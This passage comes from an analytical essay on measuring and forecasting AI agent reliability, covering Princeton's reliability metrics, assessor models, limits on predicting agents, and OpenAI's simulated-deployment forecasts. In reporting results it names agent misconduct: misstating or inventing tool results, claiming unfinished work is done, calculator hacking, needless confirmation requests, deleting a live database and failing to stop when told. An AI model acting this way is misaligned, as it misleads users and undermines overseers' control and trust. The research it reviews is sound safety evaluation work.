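A weak agent can score very well on a ratio because its success rate has little room to fall. Claude 3 Haiku's overall robustness on τ-bench is 0.98, although it fails four runs in five. The ratio is also noisy for a weak agent because it is divided by a small number of successes, only 16 in Haiku's case.

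Most models score close to 1 for handling faults, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents handle technical failures gracefully. But the test may be too gentle. It selects 20% of tool calls for a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. In the published pseudocode, the testing software, not the agent, then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so about 2% of calls return a lasting error to the agent. The agent would encounter no lasting errors in roughly two-thirds of 20-call runs.

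Changes to the environment alter the format of data but keep its meaning. For τ-bench, the software renames fields, turns 14:00 into 2:00 PM and wraps each response in an extra layer. Most models also handle these changes well. Rabanser and colleagues note that they did not test larger changes, such as a new version of a database or tool.

Rewording the tasks causes more trouble. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. A question about the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower became "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is". Most leading models lose little accuracy on the reworded τ-bench tasks, but several lose a good deal on GAIA. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.86 on GAIA, which means it loses about one in seven of its correct answers.

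Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because τ-bench has few valid actions, so a slight misreading still tends to lead to the right one. On GAIA, a misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on the mistake. Another possibility is that some rewordings lose information. In the paper's example of a stronger setting, which the main results do not use, "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me---three total". A booking agent might reasonably treat those as hand luggage. The software removes very short rewordings, but the paper describes no check that the rest keep their meaning.

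### Predictability

After finishing a task, the agent sees its full history and rates its confidence from 0 to 100. The suite compares these ratings with the results in three ways.

To score calibration, the software sorts the confidence ratings into ten equal bands, finds the gap between average confidence and average success in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. The score is 1 minus that weighted average. An agent that is always 90% confident and succeeds 55% of the time scores 0.65.

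To measure discrimination, the software pairs every successful task with every failed one and calculates how often the agent was more confident about the success. This is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. A score of 1 means the confidence ratings separate successes from failures perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better, and use the result as the score for the whole dimension.

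If A knows which tasks it can do, it can assign 100% confidence to those eight and 0% to the other two, and it scores 1 on all three measures. B's best forecast is 80% for every run. This gives it a calibration score of 1, a discrimination score of 0.5 if ties count as half, as Princeton counts them, and a Brier-based score of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. Because B's confidence is the same for every run, it doesn't help in choosing which run to check.

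An agent asked for its confidence after a run may notice an error message in its log and lower its rating, so B could in practice score above 0.84. This is a useful skill, but it means the measure captures something closer to checking than to predicting. By the time a low rating alerts a shop to a bad refund, the shop has already paid the customer. To decide whether to hand over a request at all, the shop needs a forecast before the run, either from the agent or from an outside observer.

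Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because it is the only method open to ordinary users of commercial models, who cannot see the models' internal probabilities and rarely have the data to train a separate predictor. They report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, and that discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. But their τ-bench plots show that, for most models, keeping only the most confident answers raises accuracy no more than keeping answers at random.

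Part of the improvement in calibration scores probably comes from higher accuracy rather than better confidence estimates. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its calibration score and its Brier-based score both equal its accuracy. Replacing it with a more accurate model that also always reports 100% confidence raises both scores, even though the new model's confidence still doesn't indicate when it is likely to be wrong. The Gemini models on Princeton's *Provider* page for Google come close to this pattern.

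| | GAIA accuracy | GAIA calibration | GAIA discrimination | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench calibration | τ-bench discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.63 | 0.77 | 59.0% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 71.8% | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 82.1% | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 80.8% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

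On τ-bench, calibration is never more than about 0.05 above accuracy, and the newest model's discrimination is close to chance. On GAIA, discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57 as accuracy rose. A user of Gemini 3.5 Flash gets far more correct answers than a user of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but much less help spotting the wrong ones.

GPT-5.5 looks like an improvement. On τ-bench, its accuracy is 79.5% and its calibration is 0.89. Its discrimination is 0.72, meaning that in nearly three out of four pairs of one task it got right and one it got wrong, it was more confident about the one it got right.

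Wrong answer keys also distort these scores. An agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an accuracy of 52.8% and a predictability score of 0.56 on all 50 airline tasks, compared with 71.8% and 0.78 on the 26 verified tasks. Most of its apparent overconfidence on the full set may have come from errors in the benchmark.

### Safety

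The safety score depends on how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm the violation could do. Compliance is the share of runs with no violation. When a run has a violation, GPT-4o rates its severity as low, medium or high, which the software converts to a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. If a run has several violations, only the worst counts. Risk is the probability of a violation multiplied by the average weight when one occurs, and the safety score is 1 minus risk.

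Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64.1% of its τ-bench runs, with an average weight of 0.7. Its risk is 0.641 × 0.7 = 0.45, which gives a safety score of 0.55. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its runs, with an average weight of 0.6, and scores 0.96. The most common violation across models is getting an amount of money wrong, such as a refund or charge. Other rules forbid making changes the customer did not ask for, accessing an account without checking identity, and making exceptions under pressure.

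Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. GPT-5.5's average weight of 0.6 lies between medium and high, but these labels are milder than those in the judge's instructions. Under those instructions, exposure of personal data scores between 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale and counts as "high". The software then relabels scores between 5.5 and 8 as "medium". Only violations that score above 8 get the full weight of 1, and the instructions reserve those scores for harms such as data loss and compromised systems.

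The weights also understate severe failures. Deleting a customer database counts as much as four minor errors in separate runs, and few businesses would consider those equally bad. A company could substitute its own weights if it has the judge's findings for each run.

Those findings may be wrong, because the judge is a language model and makes mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues leave human checking to future work. A violation the judge misses counts as compliance. The judge could also flag a violation that didn't happen, since it has to work out from a long conversation whether the customer agreed to a cancellation.

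The sample is small for measuring rare events. An agent that breaks no rule in 78 independent runs could still have a true violation rate of almost 4%, at 95% confidence. These runs are not fully independent, because they repeat the same 26 tasks.

This makes it hard to accept the claim in the paper's appendix that the metrics could have revealed the Replit, OpenAI and New York problems before release. For Replit, Rabanser and colleagues suggest measuring the severity of errors and testing whether a rule against deletion survives rewording. But a tester would first have had to write tasks that include a code freeze and a live database. Lemkin also worked on his app for nine days, whereas a τ-bench task has a limit of five minutes. The suite covers only part of predictability and very little of governability. None of the twelve metrics involves telling an agent to stop, so they would not have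 revealed what happened to Yue.

### The overall score

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, predictability and robustness into one reliability score with equal weights. They leave out safety because an average could hide rare disasters, as with an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Within consistency, the outcome, trajectory and resource scores also have equal weights, so outcome consistency contributes only a ninth of the total, while the Brier score contributes a third.

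Their main conclusion is that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. On Princeton's tracker, which averages the two benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku has the lowest accuracy (16.7%) and the lowest reliability (0.69). The most reliable agent has an accuracy of 74.6% and a reliability of 0.87. Accuracy rose by 58 percentage points and reliability by only 0.18, but reliability started much closer to its maximum. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, reliability improved by 58% and accuracy by 70%.

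About 0.14 of the 0.18 gain comes from the Brier score, which tends to rise with accuracy when an agent is overconfident. Consistency contributes about 0.03 and robustness less than 0.01. Outcome consistency rises only from 0.80 to 0.83. The conclusion is therefore well supported for consistency, which has barely improved. It is weaker for reliability as a whole, because the size of the gain depends on how much weight the Brier score gets, and that score partly reflects accuracy.

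Scores also differ so much between benchmarks that an average can mislead. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. A company that wants a customer service agent would learn little from the average of 0.72, which is also Claude 3 Haiku's average.

### Two objections to measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs to be measured as models become more capable. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and perfectly calibrated if it says it will always succeed. But they reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks. They also point out that two equally accurate agents can differ in the way A and B do.

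The formula for outcome consistency shows how accurate an agent must be before the objection holds. The average of a set of squared numbers is never less than the square of the numbers' average, so an agent with overall accuracy a must score at least (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy this minimum is 0.36, which is B's score, and an agent could score anywhere from there to 1. At 95% the minimum is 0.81, and at 99% it is 0.96. Capability therefore guarantees consistency only when failures are already rare. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, two agents well below that level, with accuracies of 30.8% and 33.2%, score 0.73 and 0.58 for outcome consistency.

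The same minimum applies to very weak agents. Claude 3 Haiku, at 12.9% accuracy, fails so often on GAIA that it cannot score below 0.55, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 79.2%, could have scored as low as 0.34. Both scored 0.84, which is a better result for Gemini than it appears. This metric is only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it.

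Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time is of little use, and an agent that tries several routes may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. Consistency can also hurt training, since a model has to explore to discover new strategies. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can reweight the metrics or drop any that conflict with their goals.

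This reply is reasonable, but it undermines the public ranking, which uses a single set of weights. It also applies more to the steps an agent takes than to the outcomes. A shop may not mind whether the agent checks the policy or the order first, but it does mind if the same refund request succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday. For an agent that handles payments, the shop could drop the trajectory scores and set separate minimums for outcome consistency and safety.

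Rabanser and colleagues add that the required level of reliability should depend on how closely people check the work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a good assistant to a programmer who reviews every change, but it would be unacceptable for issuing refunds overnight with no one checking.

### Bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., January 2026) approaches the same problem by splitting the errors of AI models into bias and variance. Bias is the part of the error that repeats from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. If an agent passes a task with probability p, its average error is 1 − p, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − p)², and the variance, p(1 − p).

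Agents A and B both have an average error of 0.2. A's error is all bias, because it fails the same two tasks every time. B's error is 0.04 bias and 0.16 variance, so variance makes up 80% of it. Outcome consistency uses the same variance, p(1 − p), since (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p). The bias and variance split compares this variance with the agent's total error, whereas the consistency score does not account for how often the agent fails.

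For the three models in the τ-bench table, after correcting for the small number of runs, variance accounts for about 11% of Claude 3 Haiku's error, 19% of GPT-5.2's and 31% of GPT-5.5's. Their consistency scores are similar because they have similar numbers of mixed tasks, but GPT-5.5 fails much less often, so those tasks make up a larger part of its failures.

Some of this increase follows from the arithmetic. If an agent had the same chance of success on every task, as B does, the share of its error due to variance would equal its accuracy, which is 79.5% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's actual share is 31%, which puts it closer to A than to B, though the estimate is rough because it is based on only 26 tasks.

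Running a task several times and taking the most common answer can reduce variance, but it doesn't help with bias, where the agent always gets the task wrong. Those failures require a better agent or a list of tasks not to give it. By this estimate, about two thirds of GPT-5.5's error on τ-bench is bias, so someone with a record of past runs could anticipate many of its failures without asking the agent how confident it is.

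## How well an outside observer can predict an agent

A record of past runs helps an observer predict how an agent will perform on the tasks it contains, but a user's next request is usually new. The observer can compare the new request with tasks the agent has already attempted and forecast whether the agent will succeed. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have built a research programme called Predictable AI around this idea. The observer can also infer goals and beliefs that would explain the agent's past behaviour and use them to predict what it will do next. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that this kind of reasoning has limits.

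### Predictability depends on the observer

The journal version of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, from January 2026, turns its broad definition of predictability into a formula. An observer gives a probability p̂ to each possible outcome v when system s attempts task i for user u. A scoring rule S, such as the Brier score, then compares the forecast with what happened. The unpredictability Q is the average score of the best forecaster in some family F:

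Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(v | i, s, u), v ) ]

Calculating Q therefore requires specifying a system, an outcome to forecast, a set of operating conditions (which tasks and users the system will encounter, and how often) and a family of forecasters with limited information and computing power. Changing any of these can change Q.

The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One car's success depends on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a forecaster who knows the relevant feature predicts each of them well. For two more cars, the forecaster needs both features. The last two fail in patterns that no simple function of fog and bends can capture, so forecasters limited to such functions can't predict them, though better-informed forecasters might.

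People also forecast how AI systems will behave, often poorly. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux that the paper describes, participants predicted when an AI system would succeed. Their average Brier score was about 0.25, which is what someone would get by answering "50%" every time, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor. The participants judged the AI as they would a person, so one mistake on a question they thought easy made them distrust it in general.

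A forecaster's error comes partly from missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) and partly from randomness that no knowledge can remove (aleatoric uncertainty). For an observer who knows only the 80% average, the error of 0.16 comes entirely from missing knowledge with Agent A and entirely from randomness with Agent B. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart. If B fails whenever the payment server is slow, its failures look random to a clerk but not to an engineer who can see the server's load.

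One of the paper's examples is wrong on this point. The example defines predictability as the chance that the best predictor correctly says whether a system will be right, and gives 0.20 for a system that sends complaints to one of five departments at random. But a predictor who always says "wrong" would be correct 80% of the time. The formula for Q gives the right result here. The random system's best possible Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, the same as B's, while a system that always picks the wrong department gets a perfect 0.

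### How an assessor works

An assessor is a separate model trained to forecast whether a system will succeed on a given task. To build one, researchers run the system on many tasks and record which it passes. They then train a classifier to estimate the chance of success from task features available before a run, and score its forecasts on tasks they left out of the training. Common measures are AUROC, for discrimination, and expected calibration error, which Princeton's suite subtracts from 1 to get its calibration score.

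Unlike the confidence ratings in Princeton's suite, an assessor's forecast comes before the agent has done anything. In an experiment with four GPT-3 models that reformatted messy data, the models' own confidence was slightly more accurate than the assessor's forecasts, with Brier scores of 0.096 to 0.122 compared with 0.125 to 0.144 (lower is better). However, obtaining the models' confidence meant running them first. Skipping every task to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. This raised the success rate from 55.2% on all tasks to 69.2% on the remaining ones.

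Another early test used the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents search for rewards in a simulated world. Forecasting the overall average every time gave a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own average lowered it to 0.176, and adding the size, distance and position of the reward lowered it to 0.154. Most of the improvement came from knowing which agent was playing. An organization with only one agent already has that information, so it depends on the smaller improvement from describing the task.

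### The general scales study

An assessor that learns from the wording of tasks may work only on tasks with similar wording. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes every question by what it demands, using 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, and each step up is meant to cut the share of people who could answer the question to about a tenth. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess.

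GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on the scales. Five of the researchers checked a sample of 900 ratings, and GPT-4o's scores agreed well with their consensus (0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good). The team ran 15 language models on the questions and trained an assessor for each model using only the 19 numbers. Each assessor was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. For comparison, they trained one assessor on averaged word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and another by fine-tuning a small Llama model on the full text.

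The table gives AUROC, with calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| New to the assessor | 19 demand scores | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

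On familiar tasks, a random forest using the demand scores matches a fine-tuned model. The random forest took four seconds to train, while the fine-tuned model took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The main advantage of the demand scores is on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the embeddings do worse than chance. The success rates forecast from the demand scores are still close to the actual rates on these benchmarks, but individual failures are harder to identify.

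The drop is largest for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On unfamiliar benchmarks, AUROC falls from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1 but only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail and to gaps in the combinations of demands covered. If they are right, more and harder questions would help. All 15 models are now old, so today's models would need even harder questions.

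Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web page about the version of the study published in *Nature*, gives a prediction accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure may be an AUROC, which is different from the share of predictions that are correct, since the preprint reports AUROCs of 0.882 and 0.870 for those two models. The page mentions unfamiliar tasks just before giving the figure, but the preprint's scores for these models on unfamiliar benchmarks are lower, at 0.826 and 0.818.

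The questions are also tidier than the requests an agent receives. Each has one checkable answer, and the team removed about 27% of the original set, mostly because the question or its answer key looked faulty or because two AI graders disagreed. Removing such questions is sensible when measuring ability, but a deployed agent still receives ambiguous requests. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of the benchmarks test agent-like behaviour, such as interacting with a changing environment.

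### A later test on coding agents

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, apply a similar idea to agents that write and repair software. They use item response theory, a method from school testing that places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. They also split an agent's ability into a part for the model, θm, and a part for the scaffold, θs. If the task's difficulty is β, the chance of success is

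1 / (1 + e^−(θm + θs − β))

With θm = 1 and θs = 0.5, an agent has an 82% chance of solving a task of difficulty 0 and a 38% chance of solving one of difficulty 2. The researchers estimate the difficulty, β, of a new task that has not been run from its description, the state of the code, the tests that grade the answer and a reference solution.

The table shows AUROC for some of the results. The simple baselines use past success rates. The last column comes from a model fitted to all the results, including those it is tested on, so it is an upper bound on the method's performance.

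| New to the predictor | Simple baseline | Best predictor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks in SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Pairings of a known model and scaffold, SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |

The method is best at predicting how a known model will do in a known scaffold when nobody has tested the two together. This could save money, since Ge and colleagues put the average cost of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. (*PACE* (2026) explores another way to save money, using a small set of cheaper questions without tools as a proxy for agent benchmarks.) But the formula assumes that a good scaffold helps every model equally. Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as developers train models alongside their own scaffolds.

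These numbers overstate what a user could achieve. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug has neither the reference solution nor the grading tests. With only the problem statement, a version of the predictor scored 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.845 with all the inputs. The scores also pool many agents, so a predictor can score higher just by ranking strong agents above weak ones. The baseline reaches 0.718 this way, although its forecast for a given agent is the same on every task. It would score 0.5 for a user with a single agent.

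A single difficulty scale also implies that the same tasks are hard for every agent. If Agent A fails only on orders in a foreign currency, which other agents handle easily, the formula will rate those orders as easy and miss both of A's failures. A separate assessor for A could learn the pattern if its features include the currency.

### What past behaviour can prove about future choices

Assessors assume that new tasks resemble old ones in ways the features capture. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer can prove about an agent's choices after its environment changes.

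The agent is assumed to act as if it has a model of how its world works, including factors the observer can't see. In the familiar environment this model is "grounded", meaning it gives the correct probabilities for what follows each decision. The agent always chooses the decision with the best expected result under its model. The observer knows what counts as a good result and has data on the outcomes of every decision, but cannot see the agent's model.

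The agent is weakly predictable after a change if the observer can rule out at least one decision because, under every model consistent with the data, some other decision is better. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

The paper's simplest example is a medical agent that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is healthy in 40% of patients. The agent must then treat patients who all take a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. The table shows two agents, C and D, whose models match for the familiar environment but differ for the new one. Patients fall into five equally common types, and each cell shows whether patients of that type would recover if given treatment 0 and whether they would if given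 treatment 1, in that order.

| Patient type | Blood pressure without second drug | Familiar environment (C and D agree) | With second drug, according to C | With second drug, according to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| 2 | Unhealthy | No / Yes | No / No | Yes / No |
| 3 | Unhealthy | Yes / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| 4 | Healthy | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |
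| 5 | Unhealthy | No / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| Recovery rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

In the familiar environment, agents C and D both choose treatment 1, and their models agree on the results of each treatment. Once everyone takes the second drug, C still chooses treatment 1 but D switches to treatment 0. An observer could watch either agent for years before that change without learning whether it was C or D.

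The bound comes from separating what the data settle from what they leave open. For patients whose blood pressure was already healthy, the second drug changes nothing, so the old results still apply. Treatment 1 cured all of them (40% of all patients) and treatment 0 cured half (20%). The data do not show how the other 60% would respond with healthy blood pressure. In the worst case for treatment 1, it cures none of them and treatment 0 cures them all. Its advantage is then 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, which is exactly what D's model predicts. In symbols, where Z = 1 means healthy blood pressure, Y = 1 means recovery and the subscript is the treatment, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 is

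P₁(Z = 1, Y = 1) + P₀(Z = 1, Y = 0) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

The same reasoning gives a lowest possible advantage of −0.8 for treatment 0. Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The full theorem adds terms for what the agent knows about the individual patient. Its condition for ruling out a decision is exact, because whenever the condition fails, some model that fits the data makes that decision the best.

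The formula also shows when prediction becomes possible. Suppose a share q of patients already had healthy blood pressure, whatever their treatment, and one treatment's success rate among them was higher than the other's by g. The observer can rule out the worse treatment only if q(1 + g) is greater than 1. In the example g is 0.5, so q would have to exceed two thirds. At q = 90%, a difference of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If half the patients or fewer already had healthy blood pressure, no difference is enough. An observer can therefore learn little from a long record about a situation that the agent rarely met.

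#### Knowledge that tightens or loosens the bounds

Observing the agent in more environments can narrow the range of possible models. If a change will affect both blood pressure and diet, for instance, data from an experiment that changed only diet can help. Knowledge of causes also helps. If the observer can assume that a measured factor, such as age, accounts for any hidden link between blood pressure and recovery, the bounds become strictly tighter.

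Prediction depends most on the details of the change. If the agent learns only that blood pressure now works differently, and not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can never rule out any decision, however much data there is. Knowing how common each reading is among the new patients helps somewhat. In their example, where the share with Z = 1 rises from 40% to 90%, this knowledge raises the lower bound for treatment 1 from −1, which would mean knowing nothing, to −0.55, but that is still not enough to rule out any decision.

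Weaker assumptions about the agent widen the range. If the agent's probabilities can be off by up to 0.1 (in total variation distance), the lower bound drops from −0.4 to −0.55. If it pursues a stand-in for recovery that is present in at least 90% of the patients who recover, the lower bound is −0.64. If the observer doesn't know how the stand-in relates to recovery, the lower bound is −1.

### Whether language-model agents fit the theorem

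Bellot and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a causal model of the world can describe a system able to solve tasks in many environments. They also cite growing evidence that language models learn something similar. They claim only that an agent's behaviour matches such a model, not that the agent literally contains one. Grounding is most plausible for an agent trained by trial and error in the environment where the observer watches it.

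In other ways, the theorem fits deployed agents poorly. An agent that always picks the best option would, except in ties, make the same choice each time it faced the same situation, but Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often get different results on repeated runs. Developers rarely know exactly what goal an agent has learned in training. The theorem also assumes that the observer has data on every available decision, but a shop has no data on what happens when its agent refunds every order at once. Finally, the theorem treats one decision at a time, while a run may contain hundreds of decisions, each affecting the next.

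Most of these differences make prediction harder, so the negative result probably carries over to deployed agents. It limits what an observer can prove, but the observer can still make good guesses. To prove a prediction, the observer has to allow for every model that fits the data, including strange ones like D's, in which the second drug makes treatment 0 work for everyone it previously failed except type 1. A doctor would consider that unlikely. An assessor relies on similar assumptions about which patterns will continue, and the general scales study shows that these assumptions often hold on new benchmarks. They aren't guaranteed to hold, which matters most when one wrong action could do serious harm.

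Summer Yue's test inbox is an extreme case. If it never triggered compaction, q was zero for that condition, and the formula gives −1.

### Forecasting success and forecasting actions

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* deliberately focuses on forecasting whether a system will succeed rather than what it will do. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car wants to know whether it will arrive safely, not every time it will brake. Forecasting each action would also require forecasting the other traffic. This focus is reasonable for many purposes, but it leaves out much of what users of agents need to know.

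An observer may be able to predict a system's actions without being able to predict whether they will succeed. If a system sends every complaint to the same department, its actions are completely predictable, but to forecast when it will be right, an observer has to work out where each complaint belongs. An observer may also predict the chance of success without predicting the actions. For example, an assessor may correctly give a refund agent a 5% chance of handling a foreign order successfully without indicating whether it will ask a clerk for help or pay the wrong customer. The shop can tolerate a request for help far more easily than a wrong payment. *AgentAtlas* (2026) similarly proposes that tests judge an agent's decisions and trajectory separately from its final success.

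Researchers can train an assessor to forecast a particular action. For example, they could label each past run by whether the agent paid before reading the policy, then use the same procedure described earlier. But the most important actions are rare. If an agent deletes records in one run out of 10,000, a log of 50,000 runs contains about five examples, too few to learn what leads to a deletion. The developer may still be able to estimate how often deletions will happen across all its traffic, even if it can't predict which runs will contain them.

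## Forecasting misbehaviour before release and checking the forecast

In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave once people are using it. The unreleased model answers real messages that users sent to its predecessor. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the forecasts with what happened after release. Most safety tests don't allow this comparison because they use deliberately difficult prompts, so their failure rates aren't expected to match those in ordinary use.

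### How a simulated deployment works

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave. It takes a random sample of recent GPT-5.2 conversations, cuts each one off after a user message, and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on OpenAI's list, and OpenAI adds any it finds. OpenAI then finalises the instructions for a grader, another model that checks every reply for every behaviour on the list. The share of replies the grader flags is the forecast. If OpenAI releases GPT-5.4, it runs the same grader on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compares the resulting rate with the forecast.

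The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 behaviours on the list, eleven concern content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concern conduct, such as inventing the result of a tool call or claiming to have finished work that isn't done. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files and software that calls the models directly, so the rates may not hold for those.

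### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

OpenAI registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The main comparison uses the April forecasts rather than the ones from before the release.

The table shows the rates Williams and colleagues report for six of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies. The error is the larger of the forecast and the true rate divided by the smaller, so a forecast of 10 and a true rate of 15 give an error of 1.5×. The last column shows the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

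| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Forecast error | Error if no change assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
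| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error across all its forecasts is 1.5× and that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The median is less impressive than it sounds, because assuming that GPT-5.4 would keep GPT-5.2's rates also gives a median error of about 1.5×, calculated from the published rates. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates (on a logarithmic scale) across three releases. But some behaviours are always far more common than others, and any sensible forecast will reflect that. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation works out at about 0.88 using the paper's forecasts and 0.87 using GPT-5.2's rates.

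The team had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the no-change assumption, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). Although simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, its errors on made-up facts and calculator hacking outweighed its success on tool results.

Williams and colleagues point out that simulation does better where it is most needed, beating the no-change assumption on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows before release which behaviours those will be. A manager deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have seen only the forecasts and GPT-5.2's record. Eight forecasts differed from that record by a factor of 1.5 or more. The real rate moved in the forecast direction in five of those cases and the other way in three.

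#### Forecasting the direction of change

In OpenAI's most prominent result, simulation correctly forecast whether a type of content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where its frequency changed by at least 1.5×. The rival method got seven right (54%). It checks whether the new model fails more or less often than the old one on what OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave.

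Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so the method could not forecast a direction. On the other ten cases, simulation was right on nine and Challenging Prompts on seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the 14 cases with smaller changes, Challenging Prompts was right on nine and simulation on eight. Simulation's clearest advantage is therefore that it can measure behaviours on which the difficult prompts give no information.

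Simulation also estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts for six of nine kinds of content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, because they corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes, though both corrections made their own method look worse. The forecasts made before release did not significantly beat either alternative.

To forecast whether a type of misbehaviour will become more or less common, OpenAI compares a simulation of the new model with one of the old, so that any constant bias in the simulation cancels out. For harassment, the simulations gave 37.6 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, whose real rate was 56.0, and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Scaling the old real rate by the simulated change gives 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 = 54.4, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the raw forecast of 36.5. The same correction makes the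 forecast for non-violent crime worse, moving it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the real rate was 11.4.

### Calculator hacking

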